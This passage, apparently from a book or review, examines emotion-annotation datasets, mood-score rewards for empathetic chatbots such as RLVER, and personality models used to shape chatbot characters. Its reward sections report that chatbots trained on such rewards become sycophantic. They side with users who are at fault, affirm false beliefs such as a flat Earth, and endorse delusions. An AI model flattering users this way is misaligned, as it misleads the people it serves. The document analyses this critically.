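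Alon and Ko say the clearer category names produced high agreement, with at least two raters choosing the same label for 94% of the comments. This measure is generous because any two of a comment's raters could supply the match, and the team had added extra raters where the first three disagreed. Cohen's kappa averages about 0.29 across the 27 emotions and ranges from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.10 for grief.

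Raters agreed most about emotions associated with particular words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement. Removing labels with low agreement therefore favours emotions that people express in such words. But people also write "thanks" to be polite, so the gratitude label, the most reliable in the dataset, may partly measure politeness.

To support their list, Demszky and colleagues used principal preserved component analysis, which splits the ratings of each comment into two random halves and finds combinations of labels that rise and fall together in both. They then checked whether each combination also appeared in the answers of a rater they had left out. All 27 did, with p-values below 0.0000015, compared with only 12 of 30 in an earlier study of speech.

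The list could have failed this test, because the raters labelled new comments for the final dataset. But the team had already removed the labels most likely to fail, and with this many comments, even agreement as weak as the raters had on grief can be statistically significant. The result shows that raters can tell the 27 labels apart to some degree, not that Reddit users express 27 emotions. A different list pruned in the same way might also have passed.

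### Putting 27 labels back into six families

Having found Ekman's list too narrow, the team also published a way to return to it, for users who want broader categories. The mapping puts each of the 27 labels into one of six families:

| Ekman family | GoEmotions labels |
|---|---|
| Anger | anger, annoyance, disapproval |
| Disgust | disgust |
| Fear | fear, nervousness |
| Joy | admiration, amusement, approval, caring, desire, excitement, gratitude, joy, love, optimism, pride, relief |
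| Sadness | sadness, disappointment, embarrassment, grief, remorse |
| Surprise | surprise, confusion, curiosity, realization |

One comment in the dataset reads "I'm not even sure what it is, why do people hate it". Its label is confusion, which the instructions to raters define as a lack of understanding. The team classed confusion as one of four emotions that are neither positive nor negative, and the mapping converts all four to surprise. The comment therefore becomes an example of surprise, although nothing in it suggests that the writer was surprised. The mapping also converts disapproval to anger, even though the instructions define disapproval only as having or expressing an unfavourable opinion.

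The families are based more on this sorting into positive, negative and ambiguous than on Ekman's theory. All 12 positive labels go under joy because it is the only positive emotion on Ekman's list.

The team's own classifier had an F1 score of 0.46 on the full list and 0.64 on the six families. F1 penalises both missed and false labels, and a perfect score is 1. Much of the gain is automatic, because mistaking annoyance for anger no longer counts as an error, so it is not evidence that people's emotions come in six families.

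### Six English words in 28 languages

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) returned to Ekman's six emotions and applied them to nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Tatar and Emakhuwa. Annotators could choose several emotions for a text and rated each from 0 (absent) to 3 (high intensity). The labels describe perceived emotion, meaning what most people would think the writer felt, but the guidelines don't always keep to this definition. Their example of high anger describes a man killed by a shotgun blast through a door, and it is unclear whether the anger is the writer's or the gunman's.

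The team counted an emotion as present if at least two annotators rated it above 0 and the average rating was above 0.5. Suppose two annotators rate a text 1 for anger, meaning slight anger, and the rest rate it 0. An Igbo text, which had three annotators, would average 0.67 and count as angry, but a Chinese text, which had five, would average 0.4 and would not.

Intensity labels exist for only 10 of the languages, those in which most texts had at least five annotators. The paper's main text describes rounding the average intensity up, but a formula in the appendix rounds it down, so an average of 1.4 could become 2 or 1.

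A single list of emotions makes it easier to compare languages, but it assumes that speakers of Yoruba or Tatar have words that mean roughly the same as "anger" and "fear", or can learn from the guidelines what the English words cover. It also assumes that feelings with their own names can be broken down into the six listed emotions. Muhammad and colleagues told the annotators of Algerian Arabic that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness. This resembles the claim in basic emotion theory that complex emotions combine basic ones, but the labels can't be used to test that claim because the annotators were given this guidance. The labels can show where fluent speakers disagreed about a text, but not whether they disagreed with the list.

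The Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones. Muhammad and colleagues report almost identical label counts for the two languages, with 151 texts labelled anger, 107 disgust and 332 joy in both. The Emakhuwa labels seem to have been copied from the Portuguese texts. If so, they provide no independent evidence of how Emakhuwa speakers see emotion in text.

Comparisons between the other languages are difficult too. Fear accounts for 34.7% of the labels in English and 2.2% in Chinese, but many of the English texts are personal stories from Reddit, while the Chinese ones come from the social network Weibo. To attribute the gap to culture, researchers would need similar texts in both languages. They would also need measurement invariance, meaning that the label measures the same thing in the same way in both groups.

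The wording of the English labels may have contributed to the gap. The published English data cover five emotions and omit disgust, which the team says had too few examples. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, analysed the individual English ratings and found that the raw release uses different labels: anger, fear/anxiety, happiness, sadness, social warmth and surprise. Neither paper explains the difference. One clue is a synonym list in the BRIGHTER guidelines, which has separate entries for happiness and joy but none for disgust, and may be left over from an earlier set of categories.

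If English annotators were rating "fear/anxiety", some texts labelled "fear" express only worry, which would inflate the English share. Social warmth has no counterpart in the published list. Someone who downloads only the final labels would not learn any of this.

### Patterns in disagreement

GoEmotions and BRIGHTER include every annotator's answers as well as the combined labels, so other researchers can study how annotators disagree. Öhman and colleagues did so in November 2026, and added a third dataset based on Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the whole book and then labelled its 1,677 passages, most about a sentence long, in order. They could give each passage up to three of eight emotions: Ekman's six plus anticipation and trust.

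These annotators had far more context than the GoEmotions raters. All three were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. Even so, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which by the usual guidelines would make the labels unusable.

Much of the disagreement, however, followed a pattern. The two annotators who labelled most of the book listed the same emotion first for 42% of passages but shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.41 times as often as she usually did.

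When the first annotator chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual, but each annotator gave both labels to the same passage less often than chance would predict. They apparently treated the two as alternative readings, which makes sense for a passage in which danger lies ahead. In BRIGHTER, by contrast, individual annotators combined happiness with social warmth 2.5 times as often as chance would predict.

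Annotators also draw the boundaries between emotions in different places. One of the Hemingway annotators never combined anger with joy, while another did so more often than chance would predict. The second annotator may have had a different idea of anger or simply liked to use more labels. GoEmotions has enough raters to separate these explanations. Its raters used between 0.24 fewer and 1.94 more labels per comment than others who judged the same comments, though the second-highest figure was only 0.71. After correcting for how many labels each rater tended to use, Öhman and colleagues still found raters who merged one pair of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, but kept another pair apart.

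Some apparent disagreement comes from missing answers. The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 passages. Her agreement with the first annotator, measured by F1, was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 over those 184 passages. She had probably picked clearer passages, because the other two annotators also agreed more with each other on them (0.49, against 0.38 overall). The 0.39 is therefore not a corrected figure for the whole book.

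GoEmotions told raters to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain of any emotion, so a neutral label may mean that the comment shows no emotion or that the rater couldn't tell. About a quarter of all its labels are neutral. Raters could also mark a comment as very unclear, which they did in 1.6% of judgments overall, although one rater did so in about 12.6% of their own.

BRIGHTER's intensity ratings show whether annotators disagree about an emotion's presence or its strength. Disagreement about presence varied widely across the six emotions, and was about twice as high for fear/anxiety as for anger. Among annotators who saw a given emotion, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six. The difference between fear and anger may have little to do with the emotions themselves. Anger is much rarer in the English texts, so annotators could agree on most of them by all rating anger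 0.

### What a majority vote deletes

Teams usually combine their annotators' answers by majority vote. Öhman and colleagues show how much this can hide with three hypothetical sets of answers about one passage:

| Situation | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two emotions at once | fear, anticipation | fear | no emotion |
| Competing readings | fear | fear | anticipation |
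| Missing answer | fear, anticipation | fear | left blank |

A majority vote gives "fear" in every row. It discards the anticipation label and the fact that one annotator saw no emotion or never answered. Some teams train on the share of votes instead, which keeps the minority label. But if the team treats the blank as a "no", the shares are also the same in every row, two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation. Only the individual answers show whether one annotator saw both emotions or two annotators read the passage differently.

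Answers that don't fit the list of emotion words are also lost. For one Hemingway passage, one annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the first label empty and wrote "pessimism" in a free-text box. The GoEmotions team trained its classifier only on labels that at least two raters had chosen, which removed about 4,000 comments from the training and test data. The team still released these comments and suggested that they probably include the ambiguous cases most worth studying.

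### Careless annotators or unsuitable categories

Agreement between annotators may be low because they were careless or because the categories don't suit the comments. Better annotators or more votes would help with carelessness, but would only hide a problem with the categories.

Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement. A rater who adds nearly two more labels per comment than everyone else may be choosing them without much thought, and the Hemingway annotator who left most passages blank may have lost interest, though she may also have had a strict idea of what counts as emotion. But carelessness would not make one annotator choose "anger" where another chose "disgust" so much more often than chance.

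The GoEmotions figures are also hard to explain by careless rating. The same pool of raters, with the same instructions, reached a kappa of 0.75 for gratitude and 0.14 for nervousness. Kappa tends to be lower for rare labels, which may account for part of this gap, but fear is also uncommon and had a kappa of 0.39.

Unsuitable categories are a better explanation for pairs such as anger and disgust, though not the only one. The passage may support two readings, in which case a different list might not help. Choosing one emotion may also bring a related one to mind. Öhman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes using existing labels. An experiment could separate them by having the same people relabel the same passages with a different list, or with the labels in a different order. Disagreement that changed with the list would probably come from the categories, while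 disagreement over the same passages whichever list people used would probably come from the text.

### Asking how the writer sees the situation

A designer can also ask annotators how the writer evaluates the situation instead of using emotion words. This approach comes from appraisal theory, which predicts that the same event will cause different emotions in people who evaluate it differently. Annotators might judge how pleasant the event was for the writer, whether the writer expected it or could control it, and who caused it.

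In one GoEmotions comment labelled disappointment, the writer tried to send something to a friend but somebody knocked it away. Another reader might reasonably choose annoyance. Annotators who answered appraisal questions could agree that the outcome was unwelcome and that someone else caused it, and disagree only about whether that person did it on purpose. An appraisal theorist would expect more anger if the writer thought it was deliberate. The rest of the conversation might settle the disagreement about intent. The misread description of an aunt's funeral is a similar case.

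Appraisal questions also make assumptions. They apply to an event, and many comments don't describe one. "Guilty of doing this tbph" (short for "to be perfectly honest") refers to something elsewhere in the thread, which the GoEmotions raters couldn't see. Annotators still have to infer the writer's view from the text, and they can get this wrong, as they can with emotions. If the designer wants emotion labels, they need a rule for converting the answers into emotions, such as one linking blame with anger, and this rule comes from appraisal theory.

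The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of labels does in GoEmotions. Without a question about whether somebody broke a moral rule, researchers may be unable to distinguish guilt from ordinary regret. Longer questionnaires also cost more. Asking three raters twelve questions about each GoEmotions comment would require about 2.1 million answers. Questions such as "Who caused this?" might be easier to translate into 28 languages than "fear/anxiety", but researchers would have to test this, because ideas about blame and control may also differ between cultures.

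## A simulated user's mood score used as a reward

During reinforcement learning, the new replies that a chatbot writes need scores, and paying people to score them would be slow and expensive. Some developers instead use a simulated user's mood scores, as in the earlier example of the sleepless user. An influential example is RLVER ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"), which a team at the Chinese company Tencent published in July 2025.

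### How RLVER calculates the reward

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a system the same group first built to test chatbots. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), each user has a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. A language model writes the persona from a few character traits, an age and three sentences the person might say to a friend. It also writes the background, which describes what has happened and which kinds of reply would raise or lower the user's mood. The goal is a heart-to-heart talk, and the hidden intention is what the user wants from it but may not reveal.

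After each reply, the simulator, a language model called DeepSeek-V3, answers a fixed series of questions about what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the hidden intention, and what the user thinks and feels about it. It then gives a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to a mood score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt uses the new score to generate the user's next message.

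In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on 500 such scenarios. A conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls very low, or after at most 10 turns (an appendix gives 8). The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

Suppose the simulated user is Dana, a nurse who shouted at her brother for arriving late to their father's birthday dinner. He has ignored her messages since. Her hidden intention is to hear that she was not at fault, and her mood score starts at 50.

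| The chatbot's reply | The simulator's assessment | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the silence must hurt and asks what happened | Shows interest but takes no side | +4 | 54 |
| Asks how her brother might have felt | Implies that she was partly to blame | −8 | 46 |
| Says anyone would have lost their temper | Supports her view | +9 | 55 |
| Says her brother owes her an apology | Gives her what she wanted | +10 | 65 |

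The reward is 0.65. If the second reply had taken Dana's side and earned +8, the reward would have been 0.81, so training favours taking her side.

But RLVER doesn't reward agreement in every scenario. Of the 500 simulated users, 66 share Dana's intention, 66 want help to reflect on their own behaviour, and 66 want a critical analysis of what went wrong. The rest want advice, praise, empathy, a patient listener or an explanation of other people's behaviour. The question about the brother might have raised the mood score of a user who wanted to reflect. The chatbot never sees the user's intention and has to infer it from the conversation.

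### Large gains with the same simulator

The team trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The best version, which wrote out its reasoning before each reply, scored 79.2 on SAGE's benchmark of 100 new scenarios, up from 13.3 before training. This was close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. The other three versions scored between 61.7 and 72.0. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% before training to 9% with the best version, which also improved from 37.8 to 62.1 in a test of general chat.

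Both tests use SAGE's simulated users, which DeepSeek-V3 plays by default in training and evaluation. The results therefore show that the chatbot learned to satisfy users simulated by DeepSeek-V3 in unfamiliar scenarios, but not whether people would also prefer its replies.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*. They trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with RLVER's reward as a comparison for their own method, which keeps the reward but changes the kinds of user the chatbot practises on. Three annotators rated conversations from 100 scenarios without knowing which system had produced them. Their average rating for overall support, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.3 for the untrained model, 3.0 after RLVER training and 3.5 for the new method. On a separate benchmark with a different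 automatic judge, RLVER raised the score only from 2.39 to 2.49 out of 4.

The human ratings are good evidence that the reward improves something people recognise as support. But the annotators judged conversations with a simulated user and had not come to the chatbot for help themselves.

### What "verifiable" means here

In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known correct one. Dana's conversation has no correct answer, which is why *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable".

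Wang and colleagues use the word because each change in the score follows a set procedure and comes with written reasons. They contrast this with a trained reward model, which typically gives a number without an explanation and which a chatbot may learn to exploit. The written reasons help a developer, who can read why Dana gained 10 points and may decide that the scenario needs changing. But the same language model writes both the reasons and the number, so the reasons can be plausible and wrong.

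The team also calls the scores deterministic, meaning that the same conversation should always receive the same score, but published results are less consistent than this suggests. Wei and colleagues report a SAGE score of 53.9 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, while another group that included Alibaba researchers reports 16.3 for the same model. The two groups may have used different prompts, simulator versions or model settings. The gap is more than half the size of RLVER's main reported improvement.

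A repeatable mood score is valid only if one number can express a feeling, a language model can infer that number from text, and good support raises it by the end of the conversation.

The score combines mood with engagement, because the simulator's instructions define emotion partly as "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". A grieving person can be absorbed in a good conversation and still be very sad. Dana might finish hers feeling vindicated, angry with her brother and slightly ashamed, and a score of 65 can't represent that mix. Even dimensional theories of emotion typically use at least two numbers. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) objects to single headline scores partly because they don't show developers where a system fails.

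As for the second assumption, the simulator has no independent evidence of Dana's feelings. It predicts them from her persona and from a background in which a language model has already specified what will please her. The score therefore partly measures how well the chatbot's replies match that specification.

### The correlation with a counselling questionnaire

Zhang and colleagues defend the score's validity mainly by citing its correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a relationship, particularly in counselling. The questionnaire covers how well the helper understands the client, how much the helper respects them, whether that respect is unconditional, and how honest the helper is.

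DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, filled in the questionnaire. It read the thoughts the simulator had written for the user and rated how well they matched 12 statements from a short version. By default, DeepSeek-V3 had also written those thoughts and set the mood scores, so the correlation shows that the model's scores are consistent with its own account of what the user was thinking. The correlation could be just as high if the simulated users reacted nothing like real people.

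A smaller check with human annotators is more informative. Four annotators saw the same information as the simulator at 100 points in conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. The simulator therefore predicts the direction of a change about as well as an outside reader does. The check doesn't cover the size of the change, which also affects the reward. It also doesn't show how someone in Dana's position would feel. The studies of social media posts described earlier found that outsiders often misjudge what a writer felt.

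Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with three other simulators and compared how they ranked ten chatbots. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, so the rankings don't depend much on which model simulates the user. This agreement is reassuring only if the models don't all make the same mistakes about what comforts people.

### Warmth, accuracy and agreement

RLVER made replies showing what the team calls deep empathy about eight times as frequent in the best version of the chatbot, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it may also reflect what the simulator rewards. They acknowledge that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that misses what the user wanted. They also tried a stricter user, whose score rose after 33% of a set of test replies, compared with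 52% for the standard user, but the resulting chatbot reached only 66.4 on the benchmark. They suggest that a very demanding user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This is a sensible reason to use the more lenient user, but it means that warmth often earns points whatever the user wants.

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. The warm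 models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

The team also fine-tuned some of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, which suggests that the warmth caused the problem. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

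These models learned by imitating warm replies, without a mood score, so the study doesn't show that RLVER makes a chatbot less accurate. But RLVER's own tests don't rule this out. The score of Wang and colleagues' best model on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also scored about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, with one exception, but made more errors on the other questions.

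*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026) tests mood rewards more directly. It reports that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. That figure matches the 66 users who share Dana's intention plus the 57 who want sincere praise for something they did, although wanting praise is a milder wish. A chatbot could please these users by identifying them and agreeing only with them, or by becoming more lenient with everyone. The study found that including more of them in training made the chatbot more lenient with everyone. When the researchers removed them from training, the trained chatbot remained as lenient as the untrained one.

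Publicly released models trained with empathy rewards showed the same tendency, siding more often than their original versions with people who were at fault and had asked for an honest opinion. Standard tests of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) did not detect the change. The controlled experiments used only one chatbot and one family of simulators, but they identified a cause that designers can change, the mix of users.

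Wei and colleagues give an example in which agreeing with the simulated user lowered the score. The user, an illustrator, complained that her partner dismissed her work. Her hidden intention was to gain recognition as an artist and think through what she expected from the relationship. The RLVER-trained chatbot echoed her hostility towards him, and her score fell from 40 to 10. The researchers chose this example to show the advantages of their own method, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

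### When support should not lift mood

Helping someone can require making them feel worse for a while. In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias, patients face what they fear, and their anxiety often rises before it falls. Reassurance that the front door is locked makes a person who compulsively checks it feel better, but the relief can strengthen the urge to ask again. A reward based on the user's mood at the end of a short conversation would favour reassurance.

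Medicine has similar conflicts. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of simulated emergency-care consultations, warns that training for satisfaction may lead models to break clinical guidelines when patients want something the evidence doesn't support. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes a more serious failure in reported cases of delusional conversations. Users said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, failing to separate reassuring them from endorsing the belief.

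RLVER scores replies by whether they give users what they want, so it can't represent well the difficult case of someone who needs to hear something they don't want to hear. Tencent's researchers could reply that their scenarios simulate support between friends rather than professional counselling, and that some of their simulated users want criticism. But those users are pleased to receive it, because it matches their hidden intention.

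### Rewards that replaced the single score

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks two scores from 0 to 100, one for the simulated user's negative emotion and one for their relationship with the chatbot. Each scenario has its own realistic targets. Suppose a customer demands a refund that the chatbot isn't allowed to give. Negative emotion starts at 80 with a target of 40, and the relationship starts at 20 with a target of 50. If the scores end at 50 and 35, they have moved 75% and 50% of the way to their targets, and the reward is the average, 0.625. Going beyond a target adds nothing to the reward, so the chatbot doesn't have to delight the customer to get the full reward. If the scores move in the wrong direction, the reward can fall to −1.

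This allows a good refusal to leave the user somewhat unhappy. But the formula doesn't record whether the chatbot refused. If the chatbot gave the refund, the customer would probably reach both targets too, unless the simulator's instructions prevented this. The same uncertainty affects a result in RLVER's favour. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, RLVER training raised Qwen3-8B's score on EIBench's boundary-keeping scenarios from −21.4 to −2.6, on a scale from −100 to 100. The chatbot may have become better at refusing kindly or may have given in more often.

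Zhu and colleagues have better evidence from human judgments than SAGE does. Annotators talked to pairs of chatbots in assigned roles and chose the one that handled the situation better, producing more than 4,000 judgments. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with another's. Each simulator favoured the chatbot built on its own model, so the researchers left those chatbots out of the comparisons.

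Other teams changed the reward. *Kardia-R1* (2025) scores each turn against written criteria, and *Echo-N1* (2025) combines trained reward models for empathy and human-like style. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's need for empathy as a point with three coordinates and rewards each reply for moving that point closer to zero. A good reply to a very distressed user can therefore get a higher reward than a poor reply to someone who already felt fine.

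*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty when the emotional tone of a reply is too close to the user's:

penalty = 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

A similarity of 0.8 would carry a penalty of 0.05. The paper offers these values as a theoretical starting point. The penalty discourages a chatbot from echoing a user's despair, but it is based only on similarity in tone, so a calm reply could still agree with a user's false claim that the Earth is flat.

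*Evolving Support Priorities* criticises rewards whose criteria stay the same during a conversation. A user may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance. If the criteria changed to match, the question about how Dana's brother felt might lose points in the second turn and gain them in the sixth, but the designer would still need a theory of when a person is ready to hear that question.

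## Personality models used to train chatbot characters

Developers of games, companion apps and customer-service tools often want a chatbot with a particular character. To train one, they need a description of the character that a program can use. Two popular models from personality psychology provide a format for this description. They are the Big Five, which scores a person on each of five traits, and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which assigns a person to one of 16 types.

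A personality trait is supposed to last for years and show in many situations, so developers who train a chatbot on a trait expect it to affect behaviour that the training data never covered. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends partly on what a trait is in people, which psychologists dispute.

### Five traits from a list of adjectives

The Big Five comes from the words people use to describe one another. Its originators assumed that any important difference in character will have a name, so they collected English adjectives and studied how people's ratings on them were related. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated answers. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing and energetic, so one dimension can summarise all three words. With five dimensions, or factors, the method describes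 each answer as

answer = (loading₁ × factor₁) + … + (loading₅ × factor₅) + remainder

The factors are the person's scores on the five dimensions, and the loadings show how strongly the answer to the question depends on each score. The remainder is what the factors don't explain, such as a sociable person's dislike of parties. Psychologists name each factor based on the words that load on it. They called the five openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organisation and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness (empathy and cooperation) and neuroticism (emotional instability).

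The Big Five started as a pattern in data, unlike basic emotion theory, which starts from a claim about human nature. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues point out in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* that the five factors don't follow from any extensive theory.

The pattern is well supported. Gurven and colleagues count tests in more than 50 societies on six continents that favoured it. In rich countries, scores for conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) also strongly predict job performance and wages, according to reviews cited in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019). "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

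*The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of 19 countries in which the questions grouped into the same five traits everywhere and had similar loadings. The questionnaire failed the strictest test of measurement invariance, so a score of 70 in one country may not mean the same as a 70 in another.

### Six factors, or two

Some psychologists think five traits are too few. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* gives the HEXACO model, whose sixth factor is honesty-humility, as an example of a system with more. Supporters of the Big Five can reply that additional factors often fit under one of the existing five. The choice still matters to developers because HEXACO scores honesty separately from agreeableness, so it can describe a character that is disagreeable but honest. The Big Five has no score for honesty, so a developer who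 uses it leaves honesty to chance or to some other part of the training.

The number of factors also depends on where researchers get their questions. Translated questionnaires usually reproduce the five factors, but studies that start from a language's own adjectives often don't. Openness doesn't appear in several of them. In Italy, researchers found neuroticism with translated questionnaires but not with Italian adjectives. Defenders of the Big Five answer that languages lack adjectives for some traits. This is plausible, but it weakens the assumption that led to the Big Five, which is that languages have words for the most important traits.

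Most studies supporting the Big Five tested students and other educated city dwellers. Gurven and colleagues gave a 44-question Big Five inventory to 632 Tsimane adults, who live by foraging and farming in the Bolivian Amazon and mostly cannot read. Answers to questions meant to measure the same trait did not reliably correlate, and the scores had little connection with observed behaviour. Another 430 adults rated their spouses, and the results were no better. The researchers found two main factors instead of five, which they interpreted as prosociality and industriousness.

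Translation may explain part of the failure. Tsimane has no single word for some of the English terms, so "is clever and analytical" became "Knows how to 'see' things and can make things turn good". But the five factors fitted no better among Tsimane who spoke Spanish or had been to school. In *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (2013), Bailey, Walker and colleagues also failed to find the five-factor pattern when 110 Ache people in Paraguay described themselves.

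Laajaj and colleagues investigated whether culture or the survey method causes such failures. They compared face-to-face surveys in low- and middle-income countries with questionnaires that volunteers from many of the same countries had filled in online. They used 15 questions, three for each of the five traits. All 15 grouped with the intended traits in only two of 23 face-to-face datasets, compared with 10 of 14 online ones. Similarity to the American pattern averaged 0.73 face to face and 0.90 online, and the traits tended to separate properly when it was above about 0.85.

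The online volunteers were young and well educated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interview, but it does make culture an unlikely main cause. Laajaj and colleagues suspect a combination of low education, habits such as agreeing with every statement, and the presence of an interviewer. The Tsimane results fit this explanation less well, since schooling made no difference there. These doubts matter less for a chatbot that imitates English-speaking internet users than for software that labels the personalities of rural users in Ghana or Laos.

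### A summary of behaviour or its cause

Psychologists who agree on the five factors can still disagree about what they are. Five-factor theory treats them as signs of "basic tendencies", which are inherent, cannot be observed directly, and shape how a person acts. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that such common traits are abstractions that describe an average person rather than any actual individual. *If Gordon Allport was right* uses new studies of how people answer questionnaires to support his view.

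Suppose Maria talks a lot at work and scores high for extraversion on a questionnaire. In five-factor theory, extraversion helps explain why she talks so much. If the score only summarises what she does, it doesn't explain why she does it.

Biological evidence is mixed. *Personality traits across countries* cites research in Japan, Germany and Canada that found a similar five-factor structure in genetic influences on personality, which supports the causal view. Brain scans have given it less support. *Nothing to see here*, a review of studies of brain structure, describes a large study in which only one of the five traits, conscientiousness, had any association with the brain measures, and it accounted for 0.44% of the variation. This result counts only against causes that would show in the size or thickness of brain regions.

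A language model has no genes, so this evidence doesn't apply to chatbots. But developers can make personality scores a cause of a chatbot's behavior by giving the model five scores and training it to adjust its replies to them.

### Myers-Briggs types and the cost of a cut-off

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Myers based their questionnaire on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. The questionnaire assigns people one letter from each of four pairs: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). Someone who gets I, N, F and P is an INFP.

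Critics often say that half of the people who retake the Myers-Briggs test within five weeks get a different type. Its publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, traces this figure to a 1979 study of a version that it replaced in 1998. In the company's own data on the newer version, 65% of people kept all four letters after four weeks, and 93% kept at least three. The company has a commercial interest in these numbers, but even by its count, about one person in three changed type within a month.

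The letters are more stable than the types. *Mind to move*, a study of runners that used the test, cites a median agreement of 90% for each letter over four weeks. If each of the four letters has a 90% chance of staying the same, and they change independently, the chance that all four stay the same is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is almost exactly the company's figure. The same study cites correlations of 0.83 to 0.97 between people's scores on the two occasions, so the scores themselves are stable. The types are less stable because a cut-off turns each score into a letter.

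Suppose the cut-off for extraversion is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ana scores 51, Ben 49 and Carla 95. Ana and Carla count as extraverts and Ben as an introvert, although Ana's score is much closer to Ben's. If Ana scores two points lower next month, her type changes. Such changes would be rare if most people scored near either end of the scale, but Team Technology's *Myers Briggs Criticisms*, a practitioners' page broadly sympathetic to the test, concedes that most people's scores fall in a single hump near the middle.

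The Myers-Briggs Company replies that the test identifies a preference rather than measuring an amount, much as people use both hands but still prefer one. If most people clearly preferred one side, one would expect the scores to form two groups, but they form a single hump, which makes the comparison less convincing. Imprecise questions could blur two underlying groups into one hump, but then the test would often put people in the wrong group. The company also cites correlations between its scales and the Big Five. These suggest that the questions measure something real, but they don't show that people come in types, because Big Five scores are continuous.

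There is less independent evidence for the Myers–Briggs test than its popularity suggests. In *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator*, Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 193 studies and noted that most research with the test doesn't examine how well it measures personality.

### One model for each of the 16 types

In *Machine Mindset* (2023), Cui, Lv and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 16 Myers-Briggs types in English and Chinese. They started with Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for chatbots. They used ChatGPT to choose which of the four letter pairs best suited each instruction and to write two answers, one for each letter. To create an INFP model, the team fine-tuned a model on the I, N, F and P answers, and then on questions and answers in which an INFP describes itself. They also used preference training,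 for example to make a model favour feeling answers over thinking ones.

ChatGPT had to choose a letter pair even for instructions that have little to do with personality. It assigned the most instructions to sensing or intuition and very few to extraversion or introversion. Cui and colleagues took this as a sign that the first pair has much more influence than the second. A simpler explanation is that Alpaca consists mostly of requests for information and contains few instructions about socializing.

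The researchers tested the models with a slightly reworded Myers-Briggs questionnaire and reported that the results matched the intended types. They advised treating the results as a reference point because of the questionnaire's limitations. The models had also been trained to describe themselves as their intended types, so the test was close to their training.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, extended the use of Myers-Briggs types to reward models. They created 20,000 pairs of opposing answers for each letter and trained the models to give a high score to answers that matched the target. They wrote that the Big Five's continuous scores make it hard to group similar people, and that they chose Myers-Briggs "for research convenience". Like Ekman's short list of emotions, Myers-Briggs is convenient, because each of its four letter pairs provides a ready-made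 contrast for preference training.

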